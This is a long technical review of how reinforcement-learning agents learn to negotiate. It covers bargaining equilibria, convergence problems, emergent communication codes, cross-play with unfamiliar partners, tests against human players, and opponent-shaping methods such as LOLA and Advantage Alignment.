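Suppose agent B accepts most offers early in training, so agent A learns to ask for more. B then learns to refuse large requests, and A starts to lose deals by making them. Each naive learner improves against the partner it has just played, but that partner is changing too.

Garrido-Merchán gives a small example in which learning never settles. Agent A controls a number x and earns xy, while agent B controls y and earns −xy. The equilibrium is at x = 0 and y = 0. To raise their rewards with a step size of 0.1, A adds 0.1y to x and B simultaneously subtracts 0.1x from y, so a pair that starts at (1, 1) moves to (1.1, 0.9). Each update multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by about 1.005, so after 200 updates it has grown from 1.41 to 3.83. A smaller step size slows the drift but doesn't reverse it.

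That game is pure conflict, whereas bargaining agents can both gain from a trade, so they need not spiral away like this. But selfish agents have no single quantity that both try to raise, while prosocial agents have their shared reward. Even prosocial agents can stop at a poor outcome if improving it would require both to change at once.

Garrido-Merchán also reviews Hart and Mas-Colell's 2003 theorem about deterministic learning rules without memory, in which each agent adjusts to the other's play without knowing the other's payoffs. No such rule reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game. Rules that combine randomness with a short memory can do better in some games, and REINFORCE samples its actions at random, so the theorem doesn't determine what happens in the negotiation game. But it explains why we can't assume that two learners will converge.

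The entropy bonus is another complication, because a pair of agents that is in equilibrium during training may not be in equilibrium when researchers test it. Cao and colleagues gave the bonus a weight of 0.05 for requests and for the decision to accept. If accepting is worth 0.05 more than refusing, an agent that maximises its reward plus this bonus on that one decision accepts only 73 per cent of the time. In the tests, where agents take their most probable action, it always accepts, so its partner has adapted to a less predictable agent than the one it meets there.

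### What theory predicts

Every version of the game that includes symbols has a babbling equilibrium, because neither agent gains by using the symbols while the other ignores them. Garrido-Merchán concludes that agents with an unused channel may have converged correctly, but to an equilibrium their designer didn't want, in which case a larger channel wouldn't help them.

When offers are visible and the agents know which turn is the last, economists can find the solution by backward induction, working out the final move first. In a ten-turn game, A makes its last offer on turn 9, and B must accept it on turn 10 or get nothing. This is an ultimatum game, so A can demand almost everything. A should also refuse any earlier offer that gives it less. According to *STRIDE* (2024), the solution is unique when a buyer and a seller bargain over one price, know each other's values and face a deadline.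 But in the item game, delay doesn't reduce the payoffs, so A could get the same deal early or late.

If the end is uncertain, refusing an offer is risky. The standard model of bargaining without a fixed end is Rubinstein's (1982), in which two players take turns proposing how to divide a prize of known size. Let d be the chance that the game continues after a refusal, and let s be the share that a proposer keeps. A player that refuses becomes the next proposer with probability d, so refusing is worth ds. The current proposer has to offer exactly that much, which gives

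1 − s = ds, so s = 1/(1 + d).

With d = 0.8, the first mover gets 0.56 and the other player 0.44. With d = 0.99, the first mover gets 0.5025, so the advantage almost disappears. In Rubinstein's original version, players value a later deal less instead of facing a random ending, but the calculation is the same. *Information Bargaining* (2025) gives the more general formula for players who differ in patience and notes that they agree on the first offer.

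The item game departs from this model in several ways:

- Each agent knows only its own utilities, so it can't calculate what its partner would accept.
- There are several item types, so the total to be shared depends on how the agents divide them.
- The chance of continuing isn't constant. Every game allows at least four turns. If the turn limit follows a Poisson distribution with parameter 7, cut off at 4 and 10, the chance of another turn is 0.89 after turn 4 and 0.41 after turn 9, and there is never an eleventh turn.

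Because the limit is never more than ten turns, backward induction still works for a divisible prize of known value. If A makes an offer on turn 9, it gets the whole prize if turn 10 happens. On turn 8, B therefore has to offer A 0.41, the chance of a tenth turn, and can keep 0.59. On turn 7, A has to offer B 0.57 × 0.59 = 0.33, because the chance that turn 9 follows turn 8 is 0.57, and A keeps 0.67. Continuing back to turn 1 gives A 0.54 and B 0.46. In theory, the random limit therefore removes most but not all of A's advantage.

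Real bargaining programs follow such predictions only loosely. *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) analyses more than 35,000 bargaining games that one agent played against a pool of opponents. More patient opponents held out for larger shares, as Rubinstein's model predicts, but the effect was much weaker than in the model.

In the self-play experiments in *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), agents could offer either an even split or one that kept 90 per cent for themselves. They began with the greedy offer and moved towards the even one because it was more likely to be accepted. The paper calls the greedy offer rational, but it is rational only near a deadline. With the paper's discount factor of 0.9, Rubinstein's formula gives the proposer 53 per cent, so the agents were moving towards the theoretical split.

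### A yardstick for the outcome

Equilibrium means that neither agent has a reason to change its strategy, so judging the outcome requires another standard. A common one is the Nash bargaining solution, which is distinct from the Nash equilibrium. It selects the agreement with the largest product of the two agents' gains over what they would get without a deal. In the item game, both get zero without a deal, so the product is A's points times B's points.

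In the pepper game, the pool held five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. Each pepper was worth 8 points to both A and B, each cherry was worth 7 to A and 3 to B, and the strawberry was worth 1 to A and 2 to B.

| What A gets | Points to A | Points to B | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five cherries (the Nash bargaining solution) | 35 | 42 | 77 | 1,470 |
| Five cherries and one pepper | 43 | 34 | 77 | 1,462 |
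| The deal the agents made | 37 | 35 | 72 | 1,295 |
| Everything except the strawberry | 75 | 2 | 77 | 150 |

The last row shows the kind of deal A could demand in an ultimatum game. Its joint reward share is perfect, although B gets almost nothing. The product shows this imbalance and, unlike the sum, doesn't favour the agent whose utilities are larger numbers.

Garrido-Merchán lists four properties that together hold only for Nash's solution. No other deal would help one party without hurting the other, identical parties are treated alike, the units of value don't matter, and the solution stays the same if the parties lose an option they would not have chosen. The proof that only Nash's solution has all four assumes that the parties can agree to a lottery between two deals, which the item game doesn't allow.

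An alternative rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, is meant to give each side the same fraction of the most it could get, which is close to what Cao and colleagues mean by a fair deal. This rule favours the second row, where A gets 0.57 of the pool's value and B gets 0.60.

### Ten turns

Cao and colleagues' selfish agents did much as the ultimatum game predicts when every game allowed ten turns and offers were visible.

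| Open channel | Share, ten turns | Average turns | Share, random limit | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers | 0.76 | 9.99 | 0.87 | 3.55 |
| Symbols | 0.74 | 4.29 | 0.75 | 5.36 |
| Both | 0.76 | 10.0 | 0.87 | 3.43 |
| Neither | 0.23 | 7.90 | 0.77 | 3.00 |

With visible offers, the self-interested agents' long games and low joint reward share together suggest an ultimatum. The agents used nearly every turn, and their joint share of 0.76 is close to the 0.73 expected when one agent takes everything. Long games alone aren't strong evidence, since prosocial agents, who had no reason to hold out for a lopsided deal, also used about nine turns on average while reaching a joint share of 0.96.

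It isn't clear how the agents recognised the last turn, because Cao and colleagues list no turn counter among the agents' inputs. The offers may have served as a counter, if each prompted a slightly different reply until the sequence reached an offer that B accepted.

Silent selfish agents mostly failed to agree. Their scores suggested a deal in about three games in ten, and the game lengths fit that estimate. If three in ten ended on turn 3 and the rest ran out of turns, the average would be 7.9 turns with a standard deviation of 3.21, as reported.

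The failed games may be close to the Nash equilibrium in which both agents ask for everything, refuse every request and earn nothing.

Under the random limit, the selfish agents' learning curves flattened in every configuration except the one with symbols alone. In that configuration, the agents kept switching between A taking everything and B taking everything. Their symbols carried almost no information, so the switching did not come from renegotiating a code. The agents could have ignored the symbols and settled into the silent agents' routine, so the existence of a simple equilibrium was not enough to make them converge.

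### The advantage of moving first

In the reproduction by Noukhovitch and colleagues, agent A kept a first-mover advantage even with random endings. Its slight lead with visible offers fits the calculation above. But Rubinstein's model can't explain why A took nearly everything when offers were hidden, because it assumes the responder sees an offer before deciding.

Luck in a few runs doesn't explain B's dominance in the original silent games either. Cao and colleagues plotted the average of 20 runs, with confidence bands too narrow to see except for agents with symbols alone. Some difference between the two training setups therefore probably decided which agent won.

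Learning speed may matter more than the order of moves. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), simulated farmers traded apples for bananas. In all 14 runs of one experiment, agents in one role learned to make offers, agents in the other learned to accept them, and the price favoured those making the offers. The paper's explanation is that accepting is easier to learn, so the agents that learn it first become predictable and the others then learn to exploit them.

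Noukhovitch and colleagues similarly observed that B learned too easily to accept whatever A proposed. When they required an agent to repeat its partner's proposal instead of accepting it, B did slightly better than A in games with visible offers. Repeating a visible proposal amounts to accepting it, so in theory A keeps the same advantage from the order of moves. But repeating is harder to learn than accepting, so B's improvement supports the explanation based on learning speed.

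Researchers can design the game to limit the effect of moving first. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses a similar game with three item types, tosses a coin to decide who starts. This evens out the advantage over many games, but whoever starts a given game still has it. *On Equilibria of N-seller and N-buyer Bargaining Games* (2015) has the players bid for the right to make the first offer, which leaves each of them indifferent between moving first and second.

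### Learners that converge and learners that cycle

The cheap-talk game of Crawford and Sobel is better for testing convergence because its equilibria are known. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) trained a sender and a receiver that each learned from its own rewards. The sender saw one of six values between 0 and 1 and wanted the receiver to take a slightly higher action than the receiver preferred. Both agents experimented often at first and gradually less. They ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of this bias.

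All the simulations converged, most of them to a Nash equilibrium. The test was how much each agent could gain by switching to its best reply. At the few levels of bias where the agents missed an exact equilibrium, the average gain was at most about 0.00085, compared with the receiver's expected loss of 0.117 without any information.

Babbling was an equilibrium at every level of bias, but the agents settled on it only when there was no other equilibrium. When the bias was between 0.1 and 0.3, they reached the most or second most informative equilibrium. At lower levels, where complete honesty was also an equilibrium, they often settled on a less informative one.

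Calvano and colleagues also studied a learning sender, but their receiver always knew the sender's current strategy and gave the best reply to it. They proved in 2026 that if the sender's strategy settles, it must be close to an equilibrium. They also proved that no equilibrium is stable once the bias exceeds half the gap between neighbouring values, so the sender's strategy then has to keep changing.

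The pattern of changes resembles an escalator. Suppose the possible values are 0.05 apart, the bias is 0.1, and each value has its own message.

1. A sender that sees 0.30 wants the receiver to choose 0.40, so it learns to send the message for 0.40.
2. That message now covers both values, and the receiver responds with something like 0.35.
3. A sender that sees 0.40 wants 0.50, so it moves to a higher message.
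4. As senders with other values do the same, the lowest message falls out of use and appears only by random experiment. The receiver then treats it as uninformative and chooses about 0.5, which attracts senders with values near the middle.

The highest values share one or more messages whose meanings stay fixed. The meanings of the messages for lower values keep shifting, but the receiver always tracks the current meanings, so the messages remain informative.

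This also explains how both sides can do better than in any equilibrium. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark for honesty in language models, shows that the sender's expected loss in these equilibria equals the receiver's plus the square of the bias. The same holds in the cycle because the receiver always gives its best reply, so any reduction in the receiver's expected loss reduces the sender's by the same amount. With a bias of 0.1 and a continuous range of values, the expected losses in the best equilibrium are 0.031 for the receiver and 0.041 for the sender. With complete honesty, they would be 0 and 0.010. Complete honesty isn't an equilibrium, but a cycle can come closer to it than any equilibrium does.

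Agents can communicate information even if their strategies never converge. Noukhovitch and colleagues cite a proof by Wagner that some information can get through even when the two sides' interests are completely opposed, provided their strategies keep changing.

The two sets of simulations gave conflicting results on whether biased learners converge, and at least two differences between them could explain the conflict. Condorelli and Furlan's receiver learned gradually and both agents eventually stopped experimenting, while Calvano and colleagues' receiver adapted at once and their sender never stopped experimenting entirely. Slower decay of experimentation brought Condorelli and Furlan's agents closer to the best equilibrium, but it eventually lowered the payoff of Calvano and colleagues' biased sender. Running Condorelli and Furlan's simulations with a small permanent amount of experimentation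 would show whether their equilibria survive it.

Neither result transfers directly to bargaining. In these cheap-talk games, both sides prefer the more informative equilibria, at least before the sender learns the value, whereas bargaining agents disagree about which equilibrium is best because each would like to take the pool itself. Condorelli and Furlan leave open whether, in games with this kind of disagreement, communication would break down or one agent would lead the other to its favourite equilibrium.

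Even agents that agree on the best equilibrium may not reach it. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, two hunters earn 4 points each if both hunt a stag, but a hunter who hunts a stag alone earns 1. Hunting a hare earns 3 whatever the other does. Hunting a stag is therefore the better choice only if the other hunter does so more than two thirds of the time. Under one standard learning rule with rare mistakes, both hunt hares 99.995 per cent of the time.

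A similar tendency to choose the safer option could help explain why prosocial negotiators did worse with both channels than with symbols alone, since visible offers work without a shared code. But the hunters learned by a different rule from Cao and colleagues' negotiators.

### Tests missing from the original work

Cao and colleagues report learning curves, final rewards and the content of messages, but no test of whether either agent could have done better against its finished partner. Such a test would take four steps:

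1. Freeze agent B after training.
2. Train a new agent A against it from scratch, and record how much more it earns than the original A.
3. Freeze the original A and do the same for B.
4. Add the two gains. In an equilibrium, the total is zero.

NashConv is the sum of what each agent could gain by switching to its best reply while the other agent stays the same. If a new A raised its scaled reward from 0.55 to 0.60 against the original B, and a new B raised its own from 0.58 to 0.61 against the original A, NashConv would be at least 0.08. A large value would prove that the original pair was not in equilibrium. A small measured value would be weaker evidence that it was, because the new agents might have failed to find the best replies. The new agents should also have a memory and a turn counter, since agents with only the original inputs can't test whether a strategy that uses the history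 of offers would do better.

The test would be most useful for selfish agents with visible offers, because we don't know whether the pairs that reached 0.87 had any reason to change strategy. Those pairs wasted some points, but agents that don't know each other's values may do that even in equilibrium. When offers are hidden, we already know that asking for everything is a best reply.

*Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) trains language models on several games, including a four-round negotiation over books, hats and balls, and measures how exploitable they are at successive stages of training. In an auction game, one model's exploitability rose from 0.042 to 0.250 after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example responses. It fell to 0.125 after training against pools of opponents, still above its initial value.

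A simpler check would be to save the agents at intervals during training and have every saved version play the same set of games. If their requests and acceptance decisions kept changing while their average reward stayed flat, they would be cycling like the rock-paper-scissors learner. For the selfish agents with symbols, the same records would show what changes when one agent stops taking everything and the other starts to.

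## Do the learned strategies work with other partners?

Nearly all the scores so far come from agents that trained together. Pairing agents from different training runs would show whether they have learned to negotiate in general or only with the partners they trained with.

### A code that only two agents know

A prosocial agent, B, got its partner, A, to give up a strawberry by sending the string 6, 6, 6, 4, 7, 4. The symbols are arbitrary, so if both agents swapped 2 and 6 throughout their code, they would earn exactly the same points. Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021) point out in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* that such codes are equally good but incompatible with each other. Relabelling the eleven symbols alone gives about 40 million versions of a code, and each pair of agents settles on one by accident.

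Suppose A comes from one training run and B from another, so A reads B's message as a set of values unrelated to B's real ones. A still gives each item type to the agent that seems to value it more. It keeps a type in six cases out of eleven, when its own value averages 6.67, and otherwise gives it to B, which values it at 5 on average. The expected yield per item is

(6/11) × 6.67 + (5/11) × 5 = 5.91,

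or about 0.87 of the maximum. The same agents scored 0.99 with their own partners, and silent prosocial agents scored 0.95, so a foreign code is worse than none. Real agents might do worse still, because an unfamiliar string could lead A to make an impossible request.

Bullard and colleagues show that agents can separately arrive at the same code if some messages carry a larger penalty than others and some meanings are more common. The message with the smallest penalty then stands for the most common meaning. Agents in the negotiation game have no such clue, since symbols carry no penalty and every utility is equally likely.

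*Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (2023) tested learned codes with unfamiliar partners in two cooperative games. It reports particularly bad results when the partners had learned by different methods.

### Self-play and cross-play

To measure how well learned strategies work with other partners, researchers compare the average score of agents that trained together (self-play) with that of agents that trained separately (cross-play). In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) describe a large gap between the two scores as a sign that agents rely on arbitrary conventions. *PieArena* (2026) makes a similar comparison for language models that negotiate.

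Agents can perform far worse with unfamiliar partners than with those they trained with. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained agents to play Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. Agents scored 23.97 out of 25 with their training partners and 2.52 with agents from other runs of the same method. In one mismatch, an agent hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

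Hu and colleagues reduced the gap by shuffling the colours separately for each agent during training, so that a convention tied to one colour no longer worked. The cross-play score rose to 15.32, while self-play stayed at 23.93. An agent trained this way, and also trained to recognise playable cards, did better with people too. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with it and 9.15 with a standard self-play agent.

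The loss depends on how much coordination the game requires. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured it in several small grid worlds. In laser tag, agents lost between 34 and 72 per cent of their reward when they played with agents from another training run. When they only had to collect apples, they lost 0.3 per cent.

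Cao and colleagues could have run this test without further training. They had 20 runs of each configuration, so pairing agent A from one run with agent B from another would give 380 new pairs. Such pairs may also be a fair stand-in for agents that different teams build. In the one game and training method that Wolski and colleagues tried, agents from separate implementations scored 4.85 together, while agents that differed only in their random seed scored 4.89.

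### Clear offers and clashing habits

An offer such as [4,1,0] means the same to every agent, so agents don't have to learn a new partner's code to understand it. But agents also learn which of them should give in. B took nearly everything in the original silent games, while A did in the reproduction by Noukhovitch and colleagues. If we paired the reproduction's A with the original B, each would probably demand the whole pool and wait for the other to accept. Both would then earn nothing, although each had done very well with its own partner.

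Agents can also disagree about what is fair. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, using a repeated game in which two players are paid only if they choose the same option. One option pays them 4 and 1, and the other pays 2 each. The first has the larger total and the second is more equal, so a reasonable designer could train an agent to aim for either.

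Separately trained agents did slightly worse with each other when they had learned the same standard of fairness, and much worse when they had learned different ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, where there is only one obvious way to cooperate, separately trained agents usually cooperated.

Stastny and colleagues then built agents that could switch to another standard of fairness if their partner seemed to be following it. These agents failed to coordinate only when no standard was acceptable to both. This flexibility can put an agent at a disadvantage, because if its partner accepts only one standard, the agent ends up following that one.

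The same dispute can arise in the item game. If A values every item type more than B does, giving everything to A produces the largest total reward, while an even division leaves something for B. If one agent accepted only the first division and the other accepted only the second, they would run out of turns. The agents in Stastny and colleagues' experiments at least knew each other's rewards, but agents in the item game do not.

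### One agent and a community of ten

Cao and colleagues trained some agents with more than one partner. In their third experiment, a single agent negotiated with a community of ten agents, of which either one or five were prosocial and the rest selfish. In each round of training, they drew one community member at random, had it play a batch of games with the single agent, and updated both. The community members never played each other. The paper calls the single agent "fixed" because it takes part in every game, but it keeps learning.

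In half of the settings, the fixed agent also received a label identifying its partner. Cao and colleagues tested it only against the prosocial members, all of which it had trained with. The experiment therefore shows what an agent can learn about several familiar partners, but not how it would behave with a new one.

The table gives a selfish fixed agent's own reward as a fraction of what the whole pool is worth to it.

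| Prosocial members | Open channel | Fixed A, no tags | Fixed A, tags | Fixed B, no tags | Fixed B, tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| 1 | Symbols | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | Both | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 5 | Offers | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 5 | Symbols | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | Both | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

A score of 1.00 means the selfish agent took everything it valued. When agents exchanged only offers and one member was prosocial, name tags raised a selfish agent A's score from 0.81 to 0.96.

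Tags help when offers are visible because the best demand then depends on the partner. Selfish members refuse greedy offers, so an agent that can't tell its partners apart has to demand less from all of them. With tags, it can bargain with the selfish members and take nearly everything from the prosocial ones.

When offers are hidden, asking for everything is the best policy against every partner, so a tag can add almost nothing. The high scores with symbols alone are therefore not evidence that the agents communicated. A selfish partner earns nothing by accepting a demand for the whole pool, but a prosocial partner earns about 0.73 on average because it counts the other agent's points as its own, so it has an incentive to learn to accept such demands.

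### Who benefits from a name tag?

Cao and colleagues conclude that identifying other agents aids negotiation. For selfish agents, this largely means that it helps one agent exploit another. When one agent takes everything, the joint reward share is well below what two prosocial agents achieve. Tags that helped a selfish agent take the whole pool therefore probably lowered the joint reward, though Cao and colleagues don't report it for these games.

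Prosocial fixed agents gained much less from tags, which changed their score, the joint reward share, by between −0.02 and +0.04. The score rose in seven of the twelve settings, fell in three and stayed the same in two, with standard deviations of around 0.1 in most settings. Because the tests left out the selfish members, they don't show whether tags helped prosocial agents protect themselves.

Being identifiable can have the opposite effect when agents care about their reputation. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) found that human groups contributed much more to a shared resource when members could tell who was contributing. Learning agents motivated to seek a good reputation also became more cooperative. Cao and colleagues' community had no such motivation, and only the fixed agent saw the tags.

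The network turns each tag into an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts separately for each partner. When Cao and colleagues plotted these lists in two dimensions, the partners clustered by whether they were selfish or prosocial, even in settings where tags didn't improve the score. Nobody had told the fixed agent about its partners' rewards, so it must have learned the difference from how they negotiated.

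An embedding only has to capture how to earn points with a given partner, so the clusters don't show that the agent represents its partners' goals. The agent also couldn't use the embeddings to assess an eleventh partner, which would have no embedding until the two had trained together.

### Five dialects

According to Cao and colleagues, only one community developed a useful language. It had a prosocial agent A, five prosocial members and no name tags, and its agents communicated only through symbols. They reached a joint reward share of 0.98, compared with 0.95 for silent pairs. Two settings with tags scored 0.96 and 0.97, but Cao and colleagues don't count them as successes. They suspect that tags discouraged language because agents could use them to recognise prosocial partners and then ignore the symbols.

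The five members of the successful community did not share a language. For each member's games with A, Cao and colleagues ranked pairs of adjacent symbols by how often they occurred. A shared code should have produced similar rankings, because all the members' utilities came from the same distribution. But the correlations between the ten pairs of rankings ranged from −0.23 to 0.27 and averaged 0.01, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

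A had to understand these dialects without knowing who was speaking. This is possible if the members use different strings, because A can then learn all the strings as one large vocabulary. Six symbols from a set of eleven allow about 1.8 million strings, far more than five members need to report their utilities. The members never talked to each other, so they had little reason to converge on one dialect. Learning with several partners didn't produce a common language that a newcomer could have learned from any of them.

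### Training against a pool of strategies

An agent that will negotiate with unfamiliar partners needs to recognise different kinds of partner during the game. Li and colleagues trained agents to do this in the books, hats and balls game, using only offers. Their method builds on policy-space response oracles, which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017.

1. Each side starts with a pool containing one strategy, such as making random offers.
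2. The program plays the two pools against each other and records the average points for each pairing.
3. A rule called a meta-strategy solver uses these results to decide how much weight each strategy in the pools should get.
4. Each side trains a new agent to do as well as possible against opponents drawn from the other pool according to those weights. The opponents don't learn during this step, so the new agent has a stationary target.
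5. The new agents join the pools, and the process returns to step 2.

In step 4, the agent searches through 300 possible continuations before each move. For each one, it guesses the partner's strategy and private values. It then makes the move that the search explored most often.

The agent uses Bayes' rule to guess its partner's strategy. Suppose the pool contains a stubborn strategy and a flexible one, with equal weight. The stubborn strategy opens by demanding everything 60 per cent of the time, and the flexible one does so 10 per cent of the time. After such an opening, the probability that the partner is stubborn is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.10), or about 0.86. The agent can then plan for a stubborn partner without being told which strategy the partner uses.

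Li and colleagues used the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, in two steps of the method. In step 3, it can set the weights, and five of the six best rules for setting them in Colored Trails, a three-player trading game, were based on it. In step 4, it can replace the agent's own points as the objective of the search. The agents they called "cooperative" and "fair" used the Nash solution only in step 4.

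Training against a pool makes agents less dependent on particular partners. In laser tag, a parallel version of the method cut the loss from playing with separately trained agents from 34 to 6 per cent on the smallest map and from 72 to 15 per cent on the largest. But the partners in a pool may all be alike. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) found that two standard ways of training with many partners produced agents that depended on the procedure used to produce those partners. Agents trained with deliberately slow and inconsistent partners did not develop this dependence.

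### Bargaining with people

Li and colleagues chose five agents to play against people. They had 113 candidates play each other and used the results to pick the most cooperative agent, the fairest agent and two highly competitive ones. The fifth had learned independently by playing itself, without a pool or search. Each of the 129 participants played one game against each agent and earned ten cents per point, out of a possible 10 points.

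| Agent | Person's points | Agent's points | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learner | 5.86 | 6.50 | 6.18 |
| Competitive 1 | 5.14 | 5.49 | 5.30 |
| Competitive 2 | 6.00 | 5.54 | 5.76 |
| Cooperative | 6.71 | 6.17 | 6.44 |
| Fair | 7.39 | 5.98 | 6.69 |

Games between people averaged 6.93 points, and Li and colleagues called only the fair agent's result comparable. Games with agents also ended without a deal more often, in 3.8 per cent of cases compared with 0.2 per cent between people.

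The competitive agents had ranked near the top against other programs, but they scored lower with people than the other three agents did. Many of the confidence intervals overlap, so the differences between individual agents' own scores are uncertain. Still, there is no sign that selecting agents for success against programs helped them score higher with people.

Self-play would have been a misleading guide here too, because it can understate as well as overstate how well an agent will do with strangers. The independent learner averaged 4.85 points against its own copy, the lowest of the five, but 6.50 against people. The cooperative agent had the highest self-play score, 6.67, but averaged 6.17 against people. Li and colleagues suggest that this agent may have overfitted to conventions it had learned with other agents.

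### A cooperative agent among competitors

The games between programs show what happens when a cooperative agent meets partners that don't share its aims.

| Partner | Partner's points against its own copy | Partner's points against the cooperative agent | Cooperative agent's points | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learner | 4.85 | 7.05 | 5.63 | 12.68 |
| Competitive 1 | 4.97 | 7.19 | 4.43 | 11.62 |
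| Competitive 2 | 5.04 | 6.84 | 4.32 | 11.16 |
| Cooperative copy | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 13.34 |

The cooperative agent raised the total score in every pairing. Two copies of the first competitive agent earned 9.94 points between them, while that agent and the cooperative one together earned 11.62. But the competitive agent's own score rose by 2.22 points, more than the 1.68-point increase in the total, and the cooperative agent earned only 4.43.

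Against the independent learner, the cooperative agent earned 5.63 points for itself, the most of any of the five agents, while the competitive agents earned only 3.75 and 3.20. Two demanding agents can easily fail to find a good trade, so an agent can earn more by conceding a little.

Suppose two companies each choose one of these five agents to bargain for them, and each cares only about its own points. If both choose the cooperative agent, they get 6.67 each, but either could get 7.19 by switching to the first competitive agent. If both choose the second competitive agent, they get 5.04 each and neither can do better by switching, although a company that switched to the independent learner would come within 0.02 points of that score. The second competitive agent is the only one both could choose without either having a reason to switch, but each company gets 1.63 points less than if both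 had chosen the cooperative agent.

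## Can agents that keep their own goals learn to cooperate?

Two selfish agents waste part of the reward they could have earned together, while a prosocial agent lets a selfish partner take nearly the whole pool. A better agent might care only about its own reward and still give up items that its partner values more, because doing so increases that reward. This seldom happens in a single negotiation, but if the same two agents meet repeatedly and remember what happened, each can reciprocate the other's greed or generosity.

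### What repetition makes possible

The usual model for studying this question is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In a typical version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, an agent earns more by defecting, whatever the other does.

Suppose the agents play many rounds and one plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying its partner's previous move. A partner that defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains 2 points now (5 instead of 3) and loses 3 in the next round (0 instead of 3). Let γ be the weight an agent gives to points one round later. Defecting has no net benefit if 3γ is at least 2, which means γ is at least 2/3. Garrido-Merchán compares this with grim trigger, a harsher strategy that never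 cooperates again after a defection. Under grim trigger, γ only has to be at least 1/2, because the punishment doesn't stop after one round.

Either strategy needs only one bit of memory, but Cao and colleagues' agents kept no memory from one game to the next, so they couldn't punish a partner for being greedy in the previous game.

Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. According to the folk theorem, if the agents are patient enough, almost any payoff that gives each agent at least what it could secure alone is an equilibrium payoff of the repeated game. Defecting in every round is still an equilibrium. As Garrido-Merchán points out, knowing that a learning method has reached an equilibrium in such a game therefore reveals almost nothing about how well the agents are doing.

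In practice, naive learners tend to find the bad equilibrium. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of them on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gave each agent −1 per round and mutual defection gave each −2. The agents could remember the previous round, but over 50 training runs they averaged −1.98, close to the payoff for mutual defection.

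This happens because both agents act at random at the start of training. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating against a random partner earns 1.5 points on average and defecting earns 3. The partner's next move doesn't depend on the agent's current move, so each agent learns to defect. Once both have learned this, there is no cooperation left for either to reward.

### Changing what the partner learns

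Opponent shaping tries to avoid this by having an agent take its partner's learning into account. The method that Foerster and colleagues introduced, LOLA, starts from a small change in what the agent maximises. Let θ_A and θ_B be the two agents' parameters, and let V_A be A's expected reward, which depends on both. A naive learner adjusts θ_A to raise

V_A(θ_A, θ_B).

A LOLA agent adjusts θ_A to raise

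V_A(θ_A, θ_B + Δθ_B),

where Δθ_B is the learning step it expects B to take next. That step depends on θ_A, because what B learns depends on how A has been treating it. A's update therefore gains an extra term, which is the product of two effects: how much a change in B's behaviour would be worth to A, and how much a change in A's behaviour would alter the direction in which B learns.

For example, suppose a single number describes each agent's behaviour. If one more unit of generosity from B is worth 3 points to A, and one more unit of responsiveness from A raises B's incentive to be generous by 0.5, then the extra term, which a naive learner lacks, pushes A towards being responsive with a strength of 1.5 times B's step size.

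Pairs of LOLA agents averaged a reward of −1.06 in the same prisoner's dilemma, and their behaviour was consistent with tit-for-tat 81 per cent of the time. The average reward fell to −1.17 when the agents had to estimate the necessary quantities from sampled games.

In LOLA's basic form, however, each agent needs the other's exact parameters. When agents had to estimate these from behaviour in a coin-collecting game, the share of the coins they took that matched their own colour fell from about 80 per cent to about 60. The amount of computation also grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules LOLA out for language models.

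*LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that needs less computation. It assumes only that the partner prefers actions that earn it more, so it doesn't have to model the partner's learning step. An agent can then shape its partner by changing what each action earns. The paper's example also begins with two agents that act at random. Agent A then starts to cooperate 80 per cent of the time after B cooperates and 20 per cent of the time after B defects. While B still acts at random, it earns an average of 4 points when A cooperates and 0.5 when A defects, a difference of 3.5. By cooperating now, B therefore gains 0.6 × 3.5 = 2.1 points in the next round, or 1.89 with a γ of 0.9. This is more than the 1.5 points it gives up, so B learns to cooperate.

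### The modified advantage

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) reduces this idea to a change in one number, the advantage. Most current methods for training a policy use an advantage, which measures how much better a move turned out than the agent expected in that situation. Like reward minus baseline in REINFORCE, a positive advantage makes a move more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

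Call the agent's own advantage in round t X_t and its partner's Y_t. Advantage Alignment replaces X_t with

X*_t = X_t + βγ × (Σ γ^(t−k) X_k) × Y_t,

where the sum runs over all earlier rounds k.

- X_t is the ordinary selfish term. With β = 0, nothing else remains and the agent is a naive learner.
- The sum in brackets records how well the agent has been doing with this partner. Recent rounds count more, because γ is below 1.
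- Y_t shows whether the current round is better or worse for the partner than the partner expected.
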